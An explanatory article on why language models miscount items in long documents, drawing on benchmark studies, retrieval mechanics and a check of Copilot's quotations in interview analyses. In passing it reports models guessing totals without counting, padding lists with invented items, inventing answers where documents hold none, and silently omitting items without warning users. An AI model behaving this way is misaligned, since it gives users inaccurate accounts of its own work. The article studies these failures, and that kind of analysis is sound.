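# Counting errors by language models in long documents, and how manual checking corrects them

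## What counting in a long document involves

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding a piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and many people use them for documents they don't have time to read. They often ask for a count, such as how many sources a report cites, how many interview participants mentioned a problem, or how many papers in a folder tested a certain drug. The answers are frequently wrong. The model may give the wrong number, include sources that do not exist, or write "many" instead of a number.

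Bernstein, Ramsamooj and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Categorization of the Top 100 Articles*, ran into this almost by accident. In March 2024 they searched Web of Science, a citation database, for papers on ChatGPT, Bard and large language models, and kept the 100 with the most citations. They pasted the full list of authors and journals into ChatGPT, which was running the GPT-4 model, and asked for a tally sorted by frequency. ChatGPT reported 11 papers from the *Cureus Journal of Medical Science* and 4 from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The true figures were 7 and 3. (The paper calls these a "manual extraction", but according to its methods section a Python script did the counting.)

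ChatGPT also got the author tally wrong. In a list of more than 190 names, twelve authors appeared twice and none appeared more often, but ChatGPT produced a different ranking. When the researchers asked about several papers in one conversation, ChatGPT attached information to the wrong paper, so they opened a new conversation for each paper.

They also had ChatGPT classify the papers, but the published agreement figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives 47% agreement with the human coders on research type and 92% on field of study, while the results section gives 86% and 47%. The submitted version, *After One Year, Where are Large Language Models Headed* (Bernstein, Ramsamooj and colleagues, 2024), had 86% and 92%. The team revised its list of research types between the two versions, so the 47% is probably the new figure for research type, misplaced in the results section.

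GPT-4 is now an old model. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT on April 30, 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4 from ChatGPT*), four months before the study appeared. GPT-4o, which replaced it as the default, has since been retired too (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Recent models, even small ones, count short lists almost perfectly. In *The Position Curse* (2026), a mid-sized version of Qwen3.5 scored 100% on lists of up to 20 items. Models still make errors on longer inputs. *Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (2026) found that numerical errors grew in every type of model it tested once the input passed 500 short texts.

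### Tokens and the context window

A model reads and writes text in tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. How text is split into tokens depends on the model and on details such as capital letters and leading spaces.

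The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of one million tokens for the company's current models, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Thirty interviews of 8,000 words each total 240,000 words, or roughly 320,000 tokens, and fill about a third of that window.

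So most documents that people want counted now fit in the context window, but fitting doesn't guarantee a correct count. According to the same Anthropic page, accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows. Some chat programs also drop the oldest part of a long conversation when the window fills up, or replace it with a summary. The user may not notice, and the model can't count items in text that was dropped. None of this explains why GPT-4 got the journal tally wrong, though, since a hundred journal names probably come to only about a thousand tokens.

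### The four steps of a count

Suppose someone gives a model a 60-page report and asks how many organisations funded the work it describes. A correct answer requires four things:

1. Find the candidate items, here every passage that names an organisation.
2. Judge each candidate. Is this organisation a funder or only a partner, and has it already come up under another name?
3. Add up the candidates that pass.
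4. State the total.

Researchers who build counting tests divide the work into similar steps. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) separates identifying the relevant segments, classifying them and aggregating the results, and traces most of the difficulty to identification and aggregation. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes the steps as retrieve, update and read out. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model misjudged at least one item, combined correctly judged items wrongly, or made both kinds of error.

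The task requires all four steps, but a model may produce a total without doing the first three. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models sometimes make an educated guess instead of doing the computation. A reader who sees only the total can't tell whether the model counted or guessed.

A wrong total can come from any of the four steps. The model may overlook a funder on page 41, or count a partner as a funder. It may also list twelve funders correctly but count eleven, or count twelve but write a different figure in its summary.

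Invented sources enter at the first step, when the model lists a candidate that the document does not contain. The wording of the request can cause this. *Padding to k* (2026) studied requests for more items than a document contains and found that models pad the list to reach the requested number. Some of the padding is real text from the document but the wrong kind of item, such as a partner organisation in a list of funders, which is an error of judgement. Looking up every entry in the document will expose an invented funder but will not catch the partner, because its name does appear there.

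Vague quantifiers such as "many" or "several" appear at the last step, but an earlier step may have caused them. The model may have had a complete list and summarised it loosely, or it may never have added anything up. A reader who sees only "several organisations funded the work" cannot tell which happened.

### Deciding what counts as one

The second step needs a rule, the unit of counting, that defines what counts as one item and when two mentions are the same item. If a report names the World Bank five times and no other organisation, it contains one organisation and five mentions. Someone who asks "how many organisations are in this report?" wants the first number. A model that answers five has counted the mentions correctly, so more accurate counting won't fix the answer until the question specifies which number is wanted.

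*UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026), a collection of counting questions about images, text and audio, formally distinguishes simple counting questions from harder ones. The simplest question asks for |E|, the size of the set E of all instances in a document, such as how many times the word "Figure" appears. A harder question asks for |{e ∈ E : P(e)}|, the number of instances that meet a condition P, or for the number of distinct things the instances refer to. The paper's example of the last kind is the number of non-repeated citations in a paper. A model can find every citation and still get this number wrong by counting the same source more than once.

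Systematic reviewers, who collect all the studies on a medical or social question, have had this problem for years, independently of language models. One study may appear in two reports, say one with results at three months and another with results at two years. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022), a guide to reporting such reviews, describes diagrams in which a team assesses 50 reports, excludes 40 and then includes 8 studies. The diagrams switch from counting reports to counting studies, and the 8 studies account for the remaining 10 reports because six studies had one report each and two had two each.

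Written rules help but do not settle every case. For *Padding to k*, two of the researchers each counted the items in 40 short documents without seeing the agreed answers. Most documents in the collection held no more than three items, and both researchers had helped to set the rules. One researcher's counts matched the agreed ones on 35 documents and the other's on 38. Skills in job advertisements were the hardest to count, with two and three matches out of five, because a phrase like "experience with Python and SQL" could be one skill or two.

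Bernstein and colleagues' own tables have an error of this sort. Their breakdown of the 43 medical papers has 15 rows, but nursing appears in two rows with one paper each, so there are only 14 subfields. The papers still add up to 43, but someone who counted the rows would get the wrong number of subfields.

### Measuring how wrong a total is

Once the unit is fixed, the model's count ŷ can be compared with the true count y. Under exact match, an answer is correct only if the two are equal. Absolute error is the difference between them, |ŷ − y|, and relative error is that difference divided by the true count. For *Cureus*, the absolute error was 4 and the relative error was 4/7, or 57%. For the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, they were 1 and 33%. Both answers fail on exact match, which ignores the size of the error.

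Test designers relax exact match in different ways. Bertsch and colleagues score a numerical answer as 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error, so the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* count would score 0.75 and the *Cureus* count about 0.32. An error of 4 gets the same score whether the true count is 7 or 400. Rong and colleagues use relative error and accept answers within 10% or 20% of the true count, dividing by 1 when the true count is 0. But 10% of a count below 10 is less than one item, so the 10% tolerance is equivalent to exact match for those counts. This applies to more than half of their text questions, where the median true count is 4.

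Mean absolute error can also mislead. The mean true count in the same questions is about 120 and the largest is 71,176, so a few huge documents can dominate the average. The average excludes answers that contain no number, which Rong and colleagues report separately as a success rate, so a model that fails to answer the hard questions can look more accurate than one that tries them. Phi-4 had the lowest mean absolute error on text, 9.6, but gave a usable number for only 69.7% of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 30.5 and answered 99.2%.

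### How small errors accumulate

Judging one item is usually easy, and a model that gets 99% of such judgements right sounds reliable. If the errors are independent, the chance that 200 judgements are all right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times:

0.99^200 ≈ 0.134

If a model judges each item correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 13% chance of judging 200 items without a mistake. On average, it will get two of them wrong. The chance of making no mistakes falls below one half at 69 items. For 200 items, the model would need to be right about 99.65% of the time to have an even chance of making no mistakes, and roughly 99.97% of the time to have a 95% chance.

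Treating errors as independent is a simplification. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* found that some models make many of their mistakes in a few failed runs, while others spread them across runs. When errors cluster, flawless runs are more common at the same average accuracy. For example, if a model makes 20 errors across ten documents with 200 judgements each, and all 20 fall in one document, the other nine are perfect. Independent errors would leave only one or two perfect documents.

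A total can also be right when some of the judgements behind it are wrong, because a false inclusion cancels an omission. Suppose that 100 of the 200 candidates are true items and 100 are not, and that the model misjudges 1% of each kind. The total is right whenever false inclusions and omissions are equal in number, which happens about 31% of the time. That 31% includes the 13% of runs with no errors, so more than half of the correct totals would come from item lists that contain mistakes.

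dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, give a starker example. A classifier sorts 1,500 cases, of which 1,000 belong to the class of interest. It finds 830 of them, misses 170, and wrongly admits 170 of the other 500. Only 77% of its decisions are correct, and its total is exactly 1,000.

That classifier's count can't be trusted on the next collection. It misses 17% of the true cases and wrongly counts 34% of the false ones, and these errors cancel only when two thirds of the cases are true. If only 500 of 1,500 cases were true, the same rates would lead it to find 415 of them and wrongly count 340 others, for a total of 755, about 50% more than the correct number. As dos Reis and colleagues point out, nobody can tune the errors to cancel without already knowing the share of true cases, which is what the count was supposed to find.

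For this reason, some tests check the list of items as well as the total. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, an answer succeeds only if it lists every record exactly once, in the order of the passage, and ends with a correct total that matches the list. An answer that omits one record and wrongly includes another item fails, even though its total is correct.

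## How accuracy falls as the number of items grows

Even a small chance of error per item makes an exact total unlikely once the list is long enough. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Jingxuan Chen, Mohammad Taher Pilehvar and Jose Camacho-Collados of Cardiff University tested models on lists of up to 2,000 items. Accuracy fell gradually as the lists grew, then collapsed.

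### From 2 items to 2,000

Chen and colleagues gave 16 models eight simple tasks around March 2026. Seven asked for a count, such as how many film reviews were positive, how many paragraphs were in English, or how many passages used "apple" to mean the company. The eighth asked for the sum of the answers to short arithmetic questions. Each request contained 2 to 2,000 items, or at most 200 for news articles. The team drew five different sets of items for every task and list length, for a total of 385 requests per model. An answer passed only if the total was exactly right.

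The best part of the design is that the team filtered the items before the main test. A group of models judged each item on its own, and the team kept only the items that every model in the group got right. This removed a few percent of the items for most tasks and about 12% for the hardest. The remaining items were neither ambiguous nor too difficult, so a wrong total had to come from handling many of them at once. However, the filtering group left out seven of the 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Chen and colleagues expect those models to do about as well on single items, which seems a safe assumption for the strongest ones.

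Accuracy slipped slightly on lists of roughly 20 to 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200 and came close to collapse beyond 1,000. At 1,000 items or more, no model gave the right total in over 40% of its attempts, and at 2,000 every model was below 20%. Shuffling the items made little difference. Averaged over all tasks and list lengths, the models gave the exact total this often:

| Model | Correct totals | Model | Correct totals |
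|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | MiniMax M2.5 | 62.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.3% | gpt-oss-20b | 60.8% |
| Grok 4 | 70.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 69.4% | Llama 4 Maverick | 43.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.3% | DeepSeek V3 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.5% | Llama 3.3 | 39.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 67.0% | Qwen3-Instruct | 37.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.7% |

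These averages make the models look more accurate on long lists than they are, because six of the ten list lengths are 100 items or fewer. A model that was always right up to 500 items and always wrong beyond that would also average 81.8%. At the other end of the table, Llama 3.3 averaged 39%, so it got wrong at least a third of the lists with 100 or fewer items.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better. DeepSeek R1, which does this, scored 67.5%, while DeepSeek V3, which is the same size but doesn't, scored 39.0%. The gap between the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 was just as large.

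Exact-match scoring may make the drop in accuracy look worse than the underlying errors are. Suppose a model judges 99.92% of items correctly, with independent errors. It would judge 100 items without a mistake about 92% of the time, but 2,000 items only about 20% of the time. Its totals for 2,000 items would usually be off by one or two. Chen and colleagues report how often the totals were right but not how far off the wrong ones were, so a reader can't tell whether the wrong totals were close.

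### Four kinds of wrong answer

To see where the errors came from, the team ran a second version of the test in which the model had to write down its judgement of every item before giving the total. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were too expensive to include, so these results cover the other 12 models. Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into four types:

- Key mistakes: the model's numbered list does not run from 1 to the last item.
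- Individual mistakes: the model misjudged at least one item.
- Aggregation mistakes: every judgement is right but the total is wrong.
- Combined mistakes: the model misjudged an item and also added up wrongly.

Above 100 items, combined mistakes became much more common and made up roughly 25% to 45% of failures. Models made aggregation errors at every list length, even when their individual judgements were right. On very long lists, some models also produced output that the researchers' software could not read, and these parsing errors reached nearly 30% at 2,000 items.

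The filter had already removed the hard items, so these errors show that judging an item in a long list is less reliable than judging it alone. The frequency and size of the failures vary by model. Grok 4 Fast misjudged at least one item in 22.4% of its runs, and those failed runs contained 117 misjudged items on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 13.4% of runs, with an average of 5.5 misjudged items per failed run. Spot-checking ten entries in a list therefore has a fair chance of revealing a bad run from Grok 4 Fast, but would usually miss Gemini's errors.

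### Oolong, and what happens when the labels are supplied

Bertsch and colleagues published Oolong, a larger test of the same problem, in November 2025. Its synthetic part uses ten existing collections of short texts that people have sorted into categories, such as spam and ordinary text messages, or positive and negative film reviews. The researchers removed the few examples that two middling models both got wrong. They then gave each text a date and a user number and joined texts together until they reached a set length, from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The category labels don't appear in the input. The mix of categories varies at random, so a model can't score well by assuming that half the reviews are positive.

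Some questions ask for a count or for the most common category. Others cover only certain users, or texts before or after a certain date. There are 400 test questions at each length. Labels, dates and comparisons must match the correct answer exactly. Numerical answers earn partial credit, equal to 0.75 raised to the power of the absolute error.

Under that rule, an answer of 1,010 scores only about 0.06 when the correct count is 1,000, an error of just 1%. A model with constant relative error would therefore score lower on numerical questions as the texts got longer, so the rule may account for some of the decline in the scores below.

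| Oolong, synthetic part | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 84.5 | 76.1 | 61.2 | 46.4 |
| o3 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 63.2 | 44.9 | 37.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 62.8 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 69.8 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 25.1 |

GPT-5 had the best average, but Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly ahead of it at 128,000 tokens. Gemini's score fell steeply partly because, on long inputs, it often used up its output allowance while still reasoning. Its API then returned nothing, which scored zero. DeepSeek R1 had a similar problem at every length and averaged only 13. About 60% of its reasoning traces (the working it writes before answering) contained no answer. The researchers think it was labelling every text before deciding which ones it needed.

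Bertsch and colleagues then printed the correct category next to each text, so the model no longer had to judge the texts, only find the relevant entries and add up their labels. Scores for GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano rose by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. GPT-5's score falls by 39 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, so most of its decline can't come from misjudged texts. The gains also weren't consistently larger on long inputs than on short ones, as they should have been if misjudgements were accumulating.

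The finding fits the aggregation mistakes in the Cardiff study, but Bertsch and colleagues chose categories that are easy to judge. Counting how many interview participants "felt excluded" requires harder judgements, which could well be the larger source of error there. Even with labels supplied, the model still has to find each entry and add it to the count, so a wrong count doesn't show which step failed.

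GPT-5-nano did better at its high reasoning setting than at its low one on short inputs, but the difference almost disappeared beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning helps only while the model has room to write out a label for every text in the input.

A second part of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play *Dungeons & Dragons*. Fans had already counted the dice rolls and spells by hand, and the researchers used these counts as the correct answers. The model has to infer from unscripted conversation whether somebody rolled a die, and players may mention the same roll several times. GPT-5 scored 58.7 on single episodes of about 55,000 tokens and 36.5 on three episodes together.

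### Longer text or more items

Oolong can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of items, because the two grow together. Apart from the film reviews, its texts average 39 to 90 tokens, so an input of 8,000 tokens holds roughly 80 to 200 of them, and an input of 128,000 tokens holds 1,300 to 3,200.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of items from that of text length. They added a block of meaningless sentences about green grass and blue sky to each item, which raised the average item length from about 136 to 326 tokens. For any given number of items, success rates stayed broadly the same. The position of the filler within the item also made little difference.

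Success had a Spearman correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. Spearman's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises. Part of the correlation with length must come from the number of items, since lists with more items are also longer texts. Among lists with the same number of items, the correlation between success and length ranged from −0.05 to 0.12, and no value differed significantly from zero.

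The padding test is less convincing than the correlations because its filler was easy to ignore. The filler repeated the same five sentences seven times between markers that labelled it as irrelevant. Most of a real interview is harder to ignore because it is full of passages that resemble the ones a model has to find.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, showed how much such lookalikes matter. They asked models to search a list of about 128,000 tokens for every run of five words that met five spelling conditions. Each list contained only one such run, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 93% of attempts. The researchers then altered about a quarter of the words so that each met one of the conditions, which created more places to check without making the list longer. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 5%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell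 from 99% to 7%. The main cause of failure was reaching the output limit of 16,000 tokens, so a higher limit would probably have made the drop smaller.

In another experiment, Jain and Velingker kept the input at 128,000 tokens but used shorter words to increase the list from 26,000 words to 60,000. GPT-5.4's success rate at finding five consecutive words in alphabetical order fell from 92% to 10%, this time with a limit of 128,000 output tokens. The longer list also contains more runs that are almost in order by chance, which may account for part of the drop.

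Earlier models showed a similar drop on small counting tasks. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, GPT-4o scored 1.00 when counting one word in a paragraph of at least 150 words, but 0.30 when counting six different words in paragraphs of that size.

The clearest comparisons test the same model on two kinds of question at the same lengths. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 on RULER, which mostly involves finding facts planted in a long text, and on newly generated questions of the Oolong type. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on RULER at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, so it could evidently still find facts in the longer text. Over the same range, its score on the Oolong questions fell from 71.8% to 47.9%.

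Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, found the same divergence in business documents. Roig's test, RIKER, starts with a database of invented facts and generates leases, sales reports and staff evaluations from it, so the correct answers are known in advance. Some questions concern one document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Others require several documents, such as how many leases a certain landlord has. These are the scores of Qwen3-Next-80B, the best model at the two longer lengths:

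| Input length | Documents | One-document questions | Questions across documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 110 | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| 128K | 369 | 94.0% | 80.8% |
| 200K | 637 | 88.8% | 59.6% |

Roig concludes that questions that span several documents are substantially harder than questions about one document. At 32,000 tokens, however, nine of the 33 models did better on the questions that span several documents. At 128,000 tokens, none of the 24 models did. These questions include sums, comparisons and dates as well as counts. The models were all open-weight (anyone can download them) and from 2025 or earlier. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company in this field.

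The largest RIKER collection contains only 60 leases, so any one landlord has few of them. A small total can still be difficult to reach if the model has to check hundreds of documents.

The evidence suggests that accuracy falls mainly because the model has more things to check, rather than because the text is longer. Length probably matters more in real documents than the padding test implies, because real documents contain more passages that resemble the items being counted. Thirty long interviews may have only 30 participants, but the model has to check hundreds of passages that could bear on the question.

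### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.6-sol scored 64% on Oolong's synthetic part at 128,000 tokens when it read the text directly, and between 70% and 86% when it had tools to work through the text in steps. GPT-5 had scored 46.4% at that length in November 2025. Sandlund's results for GPT-5.4, published in October 2026, fall between GPT-5's score and GPT-5.6-sol's score without tools, at 53.9% for 80,000 tokens and 55.6% for 160,000.

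The samples behind this apparently steady progress are small. Pham and colleagues used 50 questions, so their 64% could easily be ten points off in either direction, and Sandlund used 30 per length. Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *TrajLong* (October 2026) reports 78.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode on Oolong's synthetic part, while Bertsch and colleagues reported an average of 55.3% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at counting, so the two teams probably tested under different conditions.

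None of these papers tested the GPT-6 series, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on Oolong. Those models would very likely score higher than GPT-5.6-sol, but we can only guess by how much.

Two tasks in Pham and colleagues' own benchmark require a complete and exact list of items, which makes the benchmark harder than Oolong in one respect that matters for counting. In one task, the model reads about 120,000 tokens of documents on 160 people and has to name all five who meet several conditions. GPT-5.6-sol, reading directly, got the exact list in 58% of cases. In the other, the model has to find the 15 memos out of 700 that contradict the rest. GPT-5.6-sol found all 15 with no extras in 44% of cases. Across all four tasks, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 60% when reading directly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 10%.

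Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests the newest models on a related task, answering questions about long, fragmented medical records. A response passes if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. The results page is undated but lists GPT-6.2 Astra, so it reflects late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 41.7% each. The highest accuracy score is 98.9%, by GPT-6.2 Sol, while the highest completeness score is 64.8%, by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The questions are hard and don't ask for totals, but the pattern is a bad sign for counting, because an answer can contain nothing false and still leave things out.

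### Whether the model warns the user

Chen and colleagues checked whether models would report having too many items to handle and suggest splitting them up. They used the version of their test that required a judgement for every item. The model left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, and nearly all of these runs had 500 items or more. It typically judged the first few items and omitted the rest. The researchers read all 171 responses and found that only 27 included a suggestion to work in batches.

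GPT-5 Nano mentioned the difficulty most often, in 19 of its 28 incomplete runs. DeepSeek V3 and the two gpt-oss models did so in fewer than 20% of theirs, and the remaining models never did. The prompt asked for a short explanation along with the answer, which was an obvious place for a warning. These figures cover only the 12 cheaper models, and the stronger ones may mention the difficulty more often.

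Bertsch and colleagues had GPT-5-nano classify 2,400 of DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces on Oolong. In 17% of them, R1 considered whether the task was impossible or too long, but it refused outright in only 4%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more readily. On the simplest of Jain and Velingker's searches, all of its failures were refusals. A refusal is a nuisance for the user, but it does less harm than a wrong total with no warning.

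## Missed, duplicated and invented items

A count can go wrong before the model adds anything up, because the list it works from has the wrong items on it. Suppose a researcher uploads 30 interviews and asks how many participants complained about cost. The true answer is 12. Four kinds of error can spoil the list:

| Error | Example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model overlooks participant 23, who complained once, late in the interview. | 11 |
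| Double counting | The model lists "Maria" and "participant 7", who are the same person. | 13 |
| Wrong attribution | The model credits participant 4's complaint to participant 9, who never mentioned cost. | 11, 12 or 13 |
| Invention | The model lists participant 18 on the strength of a quotation that appears nowhere in the transcripts. | 13 |

Attributing a complaint to the wrong person can raise the total, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose 12 participants complained, and the model attributes a complaint by participant 4 to participant 9, who made none. If it was participant 4's only complaint, participant 9 replaces participant 4 on the list and the total is still 12. If participant 4 made a second complaint that the model attributed correctly, both people are on the list and the total is 13. If the model instead attributes participant 4's only complaint to someone already on the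 list, participant 4 is left out and the total is 11.

Double counting is a particular risk in large collections, where different documents use different names for the same thing. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of counting the chemical compounds discovered in a decade. Merging names that share a standard chemical identifier gives 7,900 compounds. Treating every distinct spelling as a new compound gives 10,200, or 29% more.

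### Why retrieval misses items

Omissions often have a simple cause, which is that the model never received the passage. When documents are too long for the context window, many tools use retrieval, meaning that they pass the model only those passages that a search finds relevant to the question. A basic version works like this:

1. The tool cuts the documents into short passages.
2. A separate program, an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
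3. The program does the same to the user's question, and the tool ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's.
4. The tool gives the language model the top k passages, where k might be 5 or 20.
5. The model answers from those passages.

Retrieving k passages suits a question like "what is the monthly rent?", because one good passage is enough to answer it. A count needs every relevant passage. If A(c) is the set of items in passage c, the correct total is the size of the union of A(c) over the whole collection, but retrieval takes the union over only k passages. Even a model that judges every passage perfectly and removes all duplicates can therefore match the true total or undercount, but can't overcount. If each passage contains one item and k is 20, the model can find at most 20 items, whether the collection holds 25 or 2,500.

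Zhu and colleagues cut 45 research papers into 4,755 passages and asked questions such as how many datasets the papers used for a certain purpose, with true counts of up to 29. With five retrieved passages per question, GPT-4o-mini received 4.2% of the passages it needed, and its median error was 50% of the true count. Its median error was also 50% without any documents, but its average error was 108%, compared with 46% with the retrieved passages. When the researchers mixed in about 11,500 unrelated passages, the share of needed passages that reached the model fell to 0.8%.

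Raising k seems the obvious remedy, but it didn't help. With 50 passages instead of five, the median error was still 50% and the average error rose from 46% to 186%. An undercount can never be off by more than 100%, so the model must have overcounted badly on some questions. (The share of needed passages supposedly fell from 9.3% to 7.2% between k = 20 and k = 50. A longer list from the same ranking can't contain fewer relevant passages, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

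One of the failed questions was "How many papers apply to the legal domain?" A relevant passage used different wording from the question, so it ranked low and never reached the model. Zhu and colleagues' system answered correctly by searching for keywords such as "legal" and "law", then broadening or narrowing the search depending on the results. Over the 45 papers, it found 62% of the needed passages, about 15 times as many as plain retrieval, but the median error fell only from 50% to 46%. A correct count requires the passages to reach the model, but the model must also judge them, merge the duplicates and add up.

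*Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) identifies two more problems with ranking passages by similarity. Cutting up documents separates facts that belong together, and passages that are on the right subject but don't answer the question take up places among the top k. In an interview study, a participant's name may be on page 1 and their complaint on page 9. If a model receives only the second passage, it doesn't have the name and can easily attribute the complaint to the wrong person or count someone twice.

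### How current tools read an upload

Most users never choose retrieval and may not know that a tool is using it. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise puts up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text directly into the context window. If a single document is longer than that, the model gets the first 110,000 tokens and can reach the rest only through a search. With several documents, the tool divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document is left.

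Given thirty interviews of 8,000 words each, the model would directly receive about 3,700 of each interview's 10,700 tokens, or roughly a third. It depends on search for the rest. OpenAI's GPT-series models run one search per question, and its o-series reasoning models typically run two or three. OpenAI warns that this approach can struggle to summarise very large documents or compare several, and recommends asking about one document at a time.

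These details may already be out of date, because the o-series is an older line of models and OpenAI describes the feature as under active development. OpenAI's more recent *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* gives a limit of 2 million tokens per text file, but doesn't explain how ChatGPT reads a file that long.

Other companies' tools have similar limits:

- NotebookLM, Google's program for questioning a set of sources, accepts 50 sources of 500,000 words each. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, a notebook with many sources triggers a search for the most relevant information, and the answer draws on what the search returns. Agrawal (2025), in *Chat in NotebookLM*, announced a context window of one million tokens and a search that approaches the sources from several angles. That should find more, but it still ranks and selects.
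- Claude's projects, which are folders of documents with their own chats, switch to retrieval on paid plans when the documents approach the context limit, according to Anthropic's *What are projects?*
- Copilot in Microsoft's Office programs sometimes reads only the beginning of a document and ignores everything after it. Microsoft's *How reference and document lengths affect Copilot responses* also notes that content in the middle of a long file may get less attention, and advises users to split long documents.

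OpenAI equates 128,000 tokens with about 200 pages, so a 60-page report fits whole in a context window of that size, and any omissions are the model's errors rather than the result of missing text. With a folder of papers or a full set of interviews, a user should assume that the model has read only part of the text unless the tool's documentation says otherwise.

### How models fill gaps

After a model has listed eleven numbered funders and written "12.", it is likely to write the name of another funder. It is also likely to fill an empty cell in a table. If a user asks for the funder of each of 40 reports and five don't name one, a good answer leaves five cells blank. To do that, the model has to detect that the information is missing and break the pattern. The models that padded their lists in *Padding to k* failed to do this.

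Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models invent an answer when they have the documents in front of them. The study used the same method as Roig's earlier test, RIKER. Some questions asked about people or companies that no document mentions, or about details that a particular document leaves out. The correct response was to say that the information wasn't there. Roig tested 35 open-weight models at four temperature settings. These are the rates of invented answers at each model's best setting:

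| Input length | Models tested | Lowest rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 35 | 1.2% | 7 |
| 128K | 26 | 3.2% | 5 |
| 200K | 11 | 10.3% | 0 |

The median model at 32,000 tokens invented an answer about a quarter of the time. At that rate, a model would invent about one funder for the five reports that have none. Some models invented answers much more often at longer lengths. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 70% at 200,000.

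A model that is good at finding facts may still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about a single document at 32,000 tokens, but in the same runs it made up answers to 53% of the questions that had no answer. A user who tests a tool by asking for a few known facts could therefore trust its lists too much.

Roig asked about one missing item at a time, so the rates don't directly show how many entries a model would invent per list. The study also left out closed models such as Claude and GPT, the strongest of which probably invent less.

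Retrieval doesn't prevent invention either, since the model may receive five passages that look relevant and answer from them even when none contains the answer. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), a system that ranked passages by similarity answered four of five questions that had no answer in the document, while a system that used plain text search answered none. Five questions are far too few to compare the two systems, but this kind of invention evidently occurs.

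### Copilot and five published interview studies

Invented quotations matter for counting because a quotation is usually the evidence that a participant belongs on the list. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, checked how many of Copilot's quotations were real. They found five health studies from before 2022 that had sorted interviews or documents into themes and published the underlying data.

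In September 2024 the team gave Copilot each dataset and asked for four to eight themes, supporting quotations and the number of participants behind each theme. The researchers then searched the data for every quotation from Copilot and the published articles, first whole and then in pieces. They classed a quotation as modified if some words had changed but the message hadn't, and as fabricated if they couldn't find all or part of it.

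| Quotations | Copilot | Published articles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36.0% | 79.1% |
| Modified | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Fabricated | 57.5% | 14.8% |

(These are averages over the five datasets. A passage in the article's text gives 9.3% modified and 44.5% fabricated for Copilot, but those are the standard deviations.)

Copilot's accuracy varied widely between datasets. Overall, 22 of its 58 quotations were correct. All 14 quotations from one dataset were correct, compared with only 8 of 44 from the other four. The dataset with no errors contained just 15 interviews, which may have helped.

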